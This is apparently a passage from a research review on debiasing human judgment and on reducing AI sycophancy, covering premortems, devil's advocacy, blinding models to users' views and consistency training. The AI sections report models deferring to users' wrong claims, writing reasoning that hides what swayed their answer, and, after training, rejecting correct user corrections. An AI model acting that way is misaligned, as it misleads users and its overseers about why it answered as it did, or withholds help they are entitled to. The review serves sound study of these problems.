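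*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested a remedy for anchoring on 60 German car mechanics and dealers who didn't know they were in an experiment. A customer brought in a ten-year-old Opel and said he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks or, in other cases, 5,000. He told half of them that a friend thought 2,800 was too low or 5,000 too high, and asked them for arguments against the figure he had given. Then he asked everyone for their own estimate.

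| Price the customer suggested | Average estimate without arguments | Average estimate after arguing against the suggested price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

Arguing against the suggested price cut its influence by two-thirds. Whether the estimates became more accurate depends on what the car was worth. An independent expert thought a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for it and sell it for 4,500. Both groups' averages moved closer to 3,300, but the average of those who had heard the high price moved further from 4,500. The friend's remark also weakens the design, because a second opinion that the price was wrong might have changed the estimates without any arguments.

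The second experiment avoided that problem. Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students to estimate the chances of two events in German politics, such as Chancellor Helmut Kohl winning the next election, after considering a supposedly random figure of 20% or 80%. Some students first listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and the rest listed none. Arguments for the event raised the estimates and arguments against it lowered them, whichever figure the students had seen. The new problem was therefore that arguing against the event, which offset the high figure, added to the effect of the low one.

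Considering the opposite helps only when it counters an error the person is making. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the technique can also distort an accurate judgment if the person corrects for an influence that wasn't there.

### Why a long list of reasons can backfire

Listing ten contrary reasons can work less well than listing two. *When Debiasing Backfires*, a 2002 paper by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, found this for hindsight bias, which makes an event seem more predictable once people know that it happened. Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were told that the British had won, some that the Gurkhas had won, and others were not told the outcome. Some of the students then listed ways the other side could have won. In the second of two experiments, all 79 students estimated how likely the result had been,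 setting aside any knowledge of the outcome.

| What the students knew and did | Average probability given to the result |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48% |
| Knew who won, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew who won, had to list 2 ways it could have gone differently | 54% |
| Knew who won, had to list 10 ways | 68% |

Knowing the result raised the estimates by about 10 points, and having to list ten alternatives increased that bias to about 20. The students who had to list ten managed nearly nine on average, far more than anyone else, yet they were the most convinced that the war wouldn't have gone differently. The first experiment, with 56 students, had a similar result. Listing two alternatives lowered the estimate slightly, but chance could explain the difference.

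Sanna and colleagues explain this by the ease of retrieval. People judge a question partly by what comes to mind and partly by how easily it comes. Someone who struggles to find a tenth reason against their view concludes that there can't be many, and takes this as a sign that the view was sound. In an earlier experiment, Schwarz and others asked people to recall either six or 12 times they had behaved assertively. Those asked for 12 rated themselves as less assertive. The pattern reversed when people could blame the difficulty on background music that they had been told was distracting.

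Sanna and Schwarz found the same backfire effect in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*. Participants listed four or 12 ways that a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Hindsight bias increased among those who had to list 12, unless they attributed the difficulty of doing so to their own lack of knowledge.

Difficulty in finding any weaknesses in a plan is evidence in its favour, because if it had dozens, some would come to mind quickly. People go wrong when they ignore how many weaknesses they were asked to list. Almost anyone would find it hard to list ten, whether the plan was good or bad, so the difficulty has a likelihood ratio close to one and should hardly affect their confidence. Likewise, finding two weaknesses easily is little evidence either way, since nearly every plan has two.

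The car experiment suggests that the harm comes from requiring people to give a set number of reasons, rather than from the number itself. The mechanics and dealers could give as many arguments as they liked. Among those who heard the high price, people who gave more arguments against it tended to make lower estimates, the opposite of what happened to the students. However, the correlation was weak enough that it might be chance. An advisor who supplied the reasons would also spare people the struggle to think of them, which is what misleads them, but the students in these experiments always had to think of their own.

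### Devil's advocates and people who mean it

De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise a 1990 meta-analysis by the management researcher Charles Schwenk, which found that people who faced a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe the usual comparison, in which the other groups receive an expert's recommendation that nobody contests. They report that groups perform better with either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, which adds a rival plan to the criticism. These experiments can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of any organised procedure for discussing a decision.

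Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that people react to an assigned critic as they do to a sincere one. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All four favoured a low amount. Each then saw messages that seemed to come from the other three but were written by the researchers. In some groups, one supposed colleague argued for a high amount out of conviction. In others, that colleague made the same arguments after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

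Afterwards, the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts in defence of their own position. The devil's advocate therefore seems to have reinforced what they already believed. But the case had no correct amount of compensation, and someone with good reasons for a low figure may be right to think mostly of those reasons, so the thoughts show how people reacted to the criticism but not whether they ended up closer to the truth.

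In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested how dissent affected the solutions people proposed to a management problem. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the position they argued, and one known to agree with it. All four used the same script. The sincere dissenter led people to propose more and better solutions, but none of the devil's advocates made a significant difference.

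Part of the explanation could be that sincere dissent is evidence in itself. If a colleague looks at the same case and reaches a different conclusion, you have some reason to think you missed something. A devil's advocate would argue against you however strong your case was, so their disagreement isn't evidence that you are wrong, although their arguments may still be good. This can't be the whole explanation, because the last kind of devil's advocate openly believed what they said and still had no effect. Nemeth suggests that people treat the discussion as an exercise once they know someone is playing a part, because they can't persuade that person to change position.

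Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found a similar difference among people with more experience of real decisions. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and observed what information each group looked for. In some groups all three members already favoured the same option, and in others one member favoured a different option. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for supporting information. Real disagreement seems to have worked partly by changing the groups' confidence.

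### When dissent improves the decision

A broader search or a longer list of ideas doesn't guarantee a better choice. To test whether people choose better, researchers need a problem with a right answer that people are likely to miss. Psychologists often use a "hidden profile", in which each member of a group knows something the others don't. Suppose candidate A has three strengths and candidate B has two. All three members of a hiring panel know both of B's strengths, but each knows a different one of A's. Each prefers B, and they will discover that A is better only if they share what they know.

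Groups are bad at pooling information that is spread among their members. In the original experiment, published in 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus found that 83% of groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information, compared with 18% when it was spread among them. Disagreement didn't help. When members had information favouring two different wrong candidates, 12% of groups chose the best one, compared with 24% when everyone's information favoured the same wrong candidate.

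Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, suspected that the 1985 experiment hadn't reliably produced the disagreements it was meant to. They also questioned later experiments whose results favoured dissent. In one, half of the groups whose members all disagreed found the right answer, compared with none of the groups whose members agreed. But each group had three members choosing among three options, so when they all disagreed, one of them had to be right from the start. The benefit might have come from having that member rather than from the disagreement.

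Schulz-Hardt and colleagues therefore gave 135 three-person groups four candidates to choose from, so that all three members could disagree and all be wrong. Groups that started out agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that started out disagreeing found the right one significantly more often, even when no member had preferred that candidate, and more often still when a member had. Groups with one dissenter did as well as groups whose members all preferred different candidates. Dissent helped mainly because it led groups to discuss the candidates more intensively, and to a lesser extent because it made their discussions less one-sided.

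This is the best evidence here that sincere dissent improves decisions as well as ideas. But the problem was designed so that sharing information would lead to the answer. If three managers have all read the same report, disagreement can make them read it more carefully, but it can't reveal facts that none of them has.

Too much conflict can also undo the benefit. De Dreu and Weingart write that disagreement before a discussion seems to improve decisions, but that the effect breaks down quickly as conflict becomes more intense. Their meta-analysis found that teams with more conflict over their work tended to perform worse. A larger 2012 meta-analysis by Frank de Wit and colleagues found no such strong link, and the relationship was more favourable when researchers measured decision quality instead of overall performance. Both rest largely on correlations, and teams may argue more because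 they are already doing badly.

### What premortems change

Advocates of premortems often cite a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might happen. Collins points out in *The premortem* that Gary Klein's well-known article on the technique describes this as a 30% improvement in the ability to identify reasons correctly. Mitchell and colleagues counted the reasons but did not assess how good they were, so the extra reasons for failure that a manager thinks of in a premortem may not be real dangers.

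In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods, and measured their confidence in the plan. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. Confidence then recovered most in the premortem group once the students had proposed solutions.

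Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found another drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's plan to make everyone change their email password after a suspected security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, those who did a premortem alone lost about as much confidence as those who did one in a group, although an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

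Lower confidence is an improvement only if the original confidence was too high. Neither experiment compared confidence with how the plan turned out, so the results can't show whether the students became more accurate.

A 2016 experiment by Dennis Gallop and colleagues came closer to testing whether premortems improve plans. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others ordinary brainstorming, and judges who didn't know which method a team had used scored its work. Collins reports that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. The problem came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also more likely to identify the serious dangers that the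 people who ran it had missed.

But people don't always act on the risks they find. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams spending a year making computer games. In their premortems, the teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons their project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. Excessive complexity was one of the main dangers they named, yet few teams made their game simpler. Every team ran a premortem, so the study can't show how many would have simplified their game without one.

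Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found a possible reason for such inaction. In four experiments with a total of 2,345 people, participants predicted basketball or American football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing were less confident, especially compared with those who imagined succeeding, but they were also more likely to blame their future failure on factors outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They did no more than the others to improve their results. Someone who expects to fail because of bad luck has little reason to prepare better. The participants worked alone on personal tasks, and a team reviewing a shared plan might find more that it could fix.

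There is a little evidence that premortems improve performance. In a 2017 experiment, 52 army cadets worked in teams to plan and carry out timed field exercises. Half the teams used a premortem and half used a standard military method. The premortem teams committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer. The experiment was small, but it measured how well the cadets carried out their plans, which confidence ratings don't measure.

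### Training people to notice their own bias

Someone trained to avoid bias might not need a devil's advocate or a premortem. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* notes that most evidence suggests little can be done to improve people's decisions. A common explanation is that people learn to spot a bias when a teacher asks about it, then forget to look for it at work.

In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported better results from a single session. Participants either played a computer game that let them make biased judgments and then gave them personal feedback, or watched an instructional video. The games reduced people's scores on tests of bias by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% two or more months later. The videos reduced them by about 19% both times. The study covered six biases, including confirmation bias. But the tests resembled the training, so they couldn't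 show whether people would apply the lessons to a decision that nobody had labelled as a test of bias.

In a field experiment published in 2019, researchers gave 290 graduate students in professional programmes a training game. Because of timetable differences, some played it before solving a business case and others afterwards. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and the students didn't know it was connected to the training. Those who had played the game first were 29% less likely to choose the worse option, which was the one that confirmed the initial hypothesis. Their written answers suggested that they had been less one-sided in testing that hypothesis.

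This is unusually good evidence that training can affect a decision, but it comes from one case, in which the mistake was to go ahead. Training that only made people more cautious would have produced the same improvement. A second case, in which going ahead was right and the tempting mistake was to hold back, would show whether the students had learned to weigh evidence or just to say no. Who had the training first also depended on the timetable, which is less reliable than assigning each student at random.

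### Conditions that recur in the successes

The evidence is strongest for techniques that make people consider a specific alternative. Asking people how they would have judged a study with the opposite result worked better than telling them to be fair, and asking what argues against a particular price worked where general warnings about anchoring had failed. These results cover different biases and come from separate groups of researchers, but the experiments were fairly small and mostly measured bias. Specific alternatives are clearly not enough by themselves, since an Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) table lists many of them and the British analysts who used one did no better.

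The evidence for keeping the list short is narrower. Quotas of 10 or 12 reasons backfired in two papers that share two authors, and all four experiments concerned past events. The same psychologists have proposed that the effect extends to predictions. If so, someone who struggled to think of 12 ways to fail would end up about as hopeful as someone who easily thought of three ways to succeed. The evidence that a large quota can do harm is stronger than the evidence that giving two reasons helps, because the two-reason groups never showed a clear reduction in bias. The game developers' long lists show that teams can come up with many reasons, but not whether the effort made them more or less confident.

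Sincere dissent has firmer support. Nemeth and colleagues in the United States found that it beat an assigned devil's advocate on measures of ideas, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in Germany found the same for information search. The advantage is less certain for final decisions, because the study of 135 hiring groups compared dissent with agreement and included no devil's advocates. If Schwenk's meta-analysis is right, a devil's advocate may still be better than no challenge when no sincere dissenter is available.

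An early start is the least certain of the four. In the hiring experiment, the disagreement existed before the discussion began, and the American intelligence analysts who became more confident after seeing balanced evidence had first committed to a prediction. *When deciding creates overconfidence* (2025) also suggests that timing matters, because people use their confidence to decide when to stop looking for information, so overconfidence can lead them to settle on an option too soon. But these experiments don't settle the question, because none of them compared people who were challenged before forming a view with people who were given the same challenge afterwards.

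## Can an AI model be made to reason independently of the user's view?

An AI model can reason independently of the user's view if it never sees that view. Telling the model to ignore the view works less well and can bias the model against it. Training models to resist users' views often makes them reject correct views and good evidence too. Structured analytic techniques have had mixed effects on the quality of models' hypotheses, and the largest test didn't measure whether they make a model less likely to adopt the user's view.

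### Turning the user's claim into a question

The simplest design rewords the user's message before the model answers. If a user writes "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds", the system changes this to "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" Dubois, Ududec and colleagues tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026).

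One study started with 40 yes/no questions that have no clear answer, on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and used an AI model to turn each into ten statements. The statements varied in which side they took, how sure the user sounded, and whether they began with "I" or "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded ten times to each of the 40 questions and 400 statements. Two AI graders then scored every reply from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement, for a total of up to 15.

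Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher than replies to questions, which scored close to zero. Scores also rose as the user sounded more certain, and they were slightly higher for "I am convinced" than for "the user is convinced".

The direction of this result is clearer than its size. On the 15-point scale, 24 percentage points would be 3.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with a median score of only 1 when 10 of every 11 prompts were statements. Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* describes the result as a "24% reduction" in agreement bias, which is not the same as a drop of 24 percentage points. If replies to questions scored near zero, the relative reduction was far larger than 24%.

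Dubois and colleagues then tested ways of handling statements. The figures below come from their statistical model, in which only the differences matter.

| What the system did with a statement | Estimated sycophancy (lower is less) |
|---|---|
| Repeated it, then answered | 1.13 |
| Repeated it, then answered under an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Rewrote it as a question, then answered | 0.16 |
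| Had a separate model rewrite it and pass on the question | −0.55 |

The design that gave the answering model only the question worked best. Changing "I" to "the user" helped less than the plain instruction did.

None of the 40 questions had a right answer, so the study can't show that rewriting makes replies more accurate. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a question contains no opinion for a reply to agree with. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that researchers typically score sycophancy with automated judges that nobody has checked against human perception. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting could subtly change a user's meaning, especially on health topics.

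A yes/no question still contains the user's claim. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the answer a user suggests from the user's stance, such as "I think you are wrong", and found that for short factual answers, the suggested answer accounted for almost all of the user's influence on the model. The manager whose new product sold well would therefore do better to ask "What could explain the strong first month?" than "Do people simply want the product?"

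### Hiding which side is the user's

In a dispute, a system can show the model the user's whole argument and hide only whose it is. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models both parties' accounts of 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning. They changed only which account they labelled "my side" and asked each model to say in one word whom it sided with.

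On average, the label's effect on GPT-4.1 was about as large as raising the probability of siding with a given party from 1% to 99%. The effect was larger for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

None of the instructions tested made either model impartial. Qwen strongly favoured the user under all of them. GPT-4.1 became less biased when told to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if this were unknown, but it still favoured the user. When told not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user, a shift about as large as a move from 95% to 5%.

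Removing information partway through a conversation can also fail. In a related experiment, Christian and Mazor showed models a case that mentioned race and gender, then a version without those details, and asked them to consider only the second. The measurable bias between groups disappeared, but the models' answers were further from those of a model that had never seen the details than when the models were given no instruction.

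Christian and Mazor got better results by giving the dispute to a new copy of the model in a fresh conversation, with the sides labelled "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". The original model then saw the copy's verdict and gave the final answer. This greatly reduced the bias but didn't remove it. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy, though the figures show only that labelling one side as the user's still affected the answer.

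A designer could avoid this by passing the copy's verdict straight to the user. The models rarely consulted a blinded copy on their own to overcome sycophancy, so the system would have to require it. Neither model is recent, and newer ones may be less biased. But a blinded copy of any model can't favour the user, because it doesn't know who the user is.

Hiding a user's theory from every part of an AI system would waste any knowledge behind it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a compromise for engineers who trace software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles. The person who reports a fault often has a theory about the cause, which may reflect expertise but may also steer every AI analyst toward the same explanation. The system gives all the analysts a neutral description of the symptoms but shows the theory to only one. Each analyst works in a separate session,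 so the theory can't leak to the others. The analyst who sees it must look for evidence both for and against it, and it is then judged alongside the others' hypotheses without special status.

### Asking once from each side

A user can also ask the same question in two separate conversations, claiming opposite views. Suppose a manager says she favours a launch, and the model estimates an 80% chance of success. In the second conversation she says she opposes it, and the model estimates 50%. The evidence was the same, so the 30-point difference comes from the view she stated.

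The comparison can reveal deference to the user in advice that looks reasonable on its own. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. Each of those users would have seen only the reply that supported them.

A third conversation that mentions no preference would give the manager a better estimate than the midpoint of 65%, because the model may have moved further in one direction than in the other. Even two identical answers can both be wrong. She would also need to repeat the check for each important decision, because an average can hide opposite errors. In Christian and Mazor's experiment, GPT-4.1 favoured users overall but favoured the other party in a minority of disputes.

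The check is still necessary with a more capable model. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) evaluated 14 leading models on data analysis and found that the models most likely to reach the correct conclusion under neutral conditions were often the easiest to push toward a different one.

### Building ACH from separate calls

The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) takes people hours or days, but a language model can do the same steps in minutes. In *LLM SATs FTW*, Roberts (2025) presented a working version of this approach at a security conference. He tested it on the question of who was behind the XZ backdoor, malicious code hidden in a widely used compression tool.

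The program divides the work into separate calls, each a fresh request to the model. One call lists hypotheses. Further calls list evidence for and against each one, and others score the hypotheses against the evidence. According to Product on Purpose, the scores run from −5 to +5 and the program adds them up for each hypothesis. The program then produces a spreadsheet, and a human analyst adds missing evidence, changes scores and makes the final decision.

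Product on Purpose warns against asking for the whole analysis in one prompt, because the hypotheses a model has just written influence how it judges the evidence. *SATs for LLM Agentic Systems*, a guide to such designs, suggests asking for competing hypotheses in the first call, with the instruction "Do not evaluate them yet". In *ACH-Grounding*, an open-source program by the developer suprathermal, the model only fills in the cells of the table, and ordinary code ranks the hypotheses. This prevents the model from choosing a hypothesis that its own table doesn't favour, as some of the British analysts did.

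The similarity of the two programs shows only that two developers had the same idea. Product on Purpose treats it as evidence that the approach works, but neither program's design shows how often its top hypothesis is right.

A pipeline like this can complete every step and still return the answer the model would have given at the start. If the question mentions a suspect, the first call may list that suspect and several weak alternatives. The evidence calls may draw on the model's memory, which can be wrong or one-sided. The scoring calls have no record of the earlier conversation, which stops one step from influencing the next, but the steps still aren't independent because they all use the same model, with the same biases.

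The totals can also mislead. If the program scores each hypothesis only on the evidence listed for it, a hypothesis with six weak pieces of evidence scored +2 each gets 12, while one with three strong pieces scored +3 each gets only 9. This rewards a long list of supporting evidence, which Heuer designed ACH to prevent. The program should instead score every piece of evidence against every hypothesis. Even then, adding scores matches Bayes' rule only if each one-point increase always multiplies the odds by the same amount and the pieces of evidence are independent. Nothing ensures the first condition, since a score of 3 may not mean the same in one call as in another.

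The reasoning written in the cells may not have produced the scores, even if it looks sound. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. The models' answers shifted toward it, and their written reasoning justified the new answers without mentioning the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. An analyst can check for this by running the pipeline again with the same evidence but a different suspect in the question. If the scores change, the choice of suspect in the question is influencing them.

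A table of evidence can still be useful when it doesn't favour one judgment over another. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a system in which an analyst wrote two opposing five-year judgments about dependence on China for magnets. The system found relevant evidence and marked how each piece bore on both judgments. Neither judgment had good support, and much of the evidence couldn't favour either one because it described problems already assumed in both. The answer depended on how fast the United States or its allies could expand processing and magnet production.

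### Fifteen models and 12 techniques

In July 2026, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues released HypoArena, a much larger test of whether structured techniques help AI models, in *Before the Action*. Its 988 cases come from biomedicine, machine learning, social science, finance, IT failures and accident investigations. The researchers took expert reports and papers and had an AI model remove the conclusions, leaving facts that could support several explanations. They then asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating.

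Each model worked through the cases in two ways. In one, it proposed hypotheses in a single pass. In the other, it chose techniques from a library of 12 and applied them in sequence, passing its notes from each step to the next. The library included analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), an assumptions check, devil's advocacy, a premortem, brainstorming, and imagining the situation from the perspective of the people involved.

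Another AI model compared the results in pairs, without knowing which model had written which. It judged how well the hypotheses fitted the facts and how insightful and well supported they were. Where a case allowed several hypotheses, it also judged how varied and useful they were as a set. It judged each pair twice, in both orders, to cancel any preference for whichever came first. The researchers turned the verdicts into ratings, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. Without the techniques, the strongest model rated about 340 points above the weakest.

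The average effect of the techniques was about zero, with nine models gaining and six losing. The effects ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of nearly 60 for Claude Opus 4.6, and had almost no correlation (−0.10) with how strong a model was without the techniques.

The published ratings show a clearer pattern when the scientific cases are separated from the investigations (finance, IT failures and accidents).

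| Change in rating with the techniques | Scientific cases | Investigations | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | −25 | +25 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +33 | +144 | +88 |
| GLM-5.1 | −34 | +72 | +19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −101 | −15 | −58 |

Ratings fell on the scientific cases for 12 of the 15 models and rose on the investigations for 11. One likely reason is that the scientific cases asked for a single hypothesis, while the investigations allowed several. Techniques that produce more possibilities help more when the answer can include them. Zhong and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the usual advice to use ACH only for questions with several possible answers and plenty of evidence.

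When the researchers read some of the models' notes, they found a failure they call candidate compression, in which a model identifies several plausible explanations but leaves most of them out of its answer. Suppose a model investigating a server crash thinks of a memory leak, two programs waiting on each other, a faulty update and a sudden rise in traffic. An ACH step ranks the memory leak first, a devil's advocate step examines only that explanation, and the final answer mentions only the memory leak. Each step is reasonable, but the user never hears about the other three explanations. A designer could prevent this by keeping the full list outside the model's notes and requiring a reason for each deletion.

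Zhong and colleagues noticed this in several cases but didn't count how often it happened. It probably isn't the main reason for Claude Opus 4.6's decline, because most of the decline came from scientific cases, where the answer could include only one hypothesis anyway.

HypoArena rates how good hypotheses look before an investigation, not whether they turn out to be true. Experts made 1,500 comparisons and ranked the models in nearly the same order as the AI judge overall, though agreement was much weaker in biomedicine. The cases include no user with an opinion, so a model could score very well and still drop its best hypothesis as soon as a manager objected.

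### A second model as critic

A second model helps most when it does something the first can't. The separate model in *Ask Don't Tell* helped because it kept the user's statement away from the model that answered. A critic model that reads the whole conversation also sees the user's opinion, and may defer to it for the same reasons the answering model would.

In the system for self-driving vehicles, a separate model rates the pooled hypotheses on five criteria, and a fixed formula combines those ratings with the number of analysts that proposed each hypothesis. This guards against a mistake made by only one analyst. But if the analysts run on the same model, they are likely to share errors, so agreement among five of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. Even using different models gives little certainty about a single case. When Zhong and colleagues used a second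 AI judge, it agreed with the first on only 66% of individual comparisons, although the two produced similar overall rankings.

The critic's effect also depends on how much the first model is allowed to write before it answers again. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that this affected how often challenges made models abandon correct answers compared with how often they made models fix wrong ones. When models had room to reason, even a challenge that contained no information helped them correct themselves. A system that asks "Are you sure?" and accepts a one-word answer may therefore make the model give in when a longer reply would have helped it reconsider.

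### Training models to resist

Developers can also try to change the model itself. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes an early attempt to do this by training models on artificial examples. The training worked best when the researchers removed claims that the model couldn't correctly label true or false, presumably because a model must have an answer before it can learn to keep it when a user disagrees.

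A newer method, consistency training, teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the user has expressed a preference. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) paired ordinary questions with versions in which the user preferred a wrong answer, such as 5 for 2 + 2. The model learned to answer each altered question as it had answered the original. The test measured how often models picked the answer the user suggested.

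But users are sometimes right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) applied four kinds of consistency training to two small open models and tested them with both correct and wrong suggestions. All four made the models resist wrong suggestions, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much, even on questions the models got wrong on their own.

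The training encourages the model to ignore users' suggestions, because ignoring all of them is the easiest way to give the same answer with and without one. Only 239 of the 1,213 training suggestions were correct, about the rate expected from random guessing among five options. A model could learn from these examples that users' suggestions are worthless, which is a fair conclusion from the data but would be wrong for a user who knows the subject.

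The resistance also depended on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. In training, the suggestion always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions by less than a tenth. Those methods might give little protection to a user who describes a plan at length and adds "I think we should go ahead" in the last line.

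Training only on examples where the user is right causes the opposite problem. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic examples in which it confirmed users' correct answers, and the model learned to confirm wrong answers too.

### When resistance becomes overcorrection

Overcorrection is easiest to see when users supply the right answer. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), a simulated user offered the correct answers to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, adding "I am not sure". Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections.

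Models can also become less responsive to evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separated two reasons a model might change its answer. In one test, the user disputed a correct answer without giving evidence. In the other, the model had answered wrongly and received a note containing evidence for the right answer. A good advisor would hold firm in the first and change its answer in the second.

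Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking task made it 33 percentage points less likely to give in, but also 54 points less likely to correct itself when it saw good evidence. On questions about people and other named subjects, the same kind of training reduced giving in by 42 points and improved the use of evidence by 10. The trade-off between resisting pressure and using evidence is therefore common but not inevitable. Training for both goals at once still failed to improve both in seven of 16 combinations of model and task.

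These experiments used small models, but the largest commercial ones show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models adopted a suggested answer that conflicted with their own. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 was harder to mislead but also less likely to accept a correct answer. A test of sycophancy alone would make Opus 5 look like the better advisor because it would not measure how the models respond to trustworthy sources.

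Instructions against sycophancy had the same side effect of making models less willing to accept answers from reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user.

Shapira and colleagues think models follow users partly for the same reason they follow documents, because both add information to the prompt. Their best evidence is a test in which they told models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The models followed the user's wrong claim about as often as before, so trying to please the user doesn't seem to explain much of the deference on factual questions like these. Hiding the user's claim from the model should therefore work better than telling the model that the user won't see its answer.

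The reinforcement learning method in the 2025 paper on corrections raised models' acceptance of correct answers to between 65% and 80%, depending on the model, while also making them more resistant to wrong ones. A developer who reports only how often a model resists wrong users doesn't show whether the model also accepts correct answers.

### What a blinded model cannot know

Hiding the user's view can also hide facts that only the user knows. Suppose a blinded model gives a plan a 40% chance of success, based on similar products and public information. The manager knows that her largest customer has privately promised an order, and such a promise is four times as likely if the plan will succeed as if it will fail. Taking the promise into account raises the estimate to 73%, so she would be wrong to adopt the model's answer, even though the model reasoned correctly from the information it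 had.

A better design would hide the manager's conclusion from the model but keep her reasons. If she writes "I expect this to work because our largest customer has promised an order", the system could tell the model only that the largest customer has promised an order. This wouldn't remove her influence completely, because a manager who favours a plan is more likely to mention the customer who promised an order than the one who left. Christian and Mazor avoided this problem by giving the model both parties' accounts, which it would seldom have in a real quarrel. The system could reduce the bias by asking every user for the facts on both sides before the analysis begins.

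How the user presents a fact also affects how a model responds to it. Ma and colleagues gave four models the same evidence, either as a reference note or as something the user thought. All four corrected their mistakes less often when the evidence came as the user's opinion. The manager should therefore attach the customer's letter instead of summarising it.

A manager's expertise is harder to convey to a model. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' wrong opinions about equally often whether the users called themselves beginners or advanced. But Shapira and colleagues, who tested newer models, found that the more often a source was said to have been right before, the more often the models followed it. A manager who has correctly predicted the results of seven of her last ten launches would do better to report that record than to say she is experienced.

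Blinding also hides the user's goals from the model. The model can still estimate the chance of success, but whether 40% is good enough depends on what she stands to gain and lose. The system could therefore record the blinded estimate before asking her about gains and losses. Her answers should change the recommendation but not the probability. If the probability rises after she says how much she wants the launch, she can see the change by comparing it with the recorded estimate.

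## What happens when an AI advisor challenges the person it advises?

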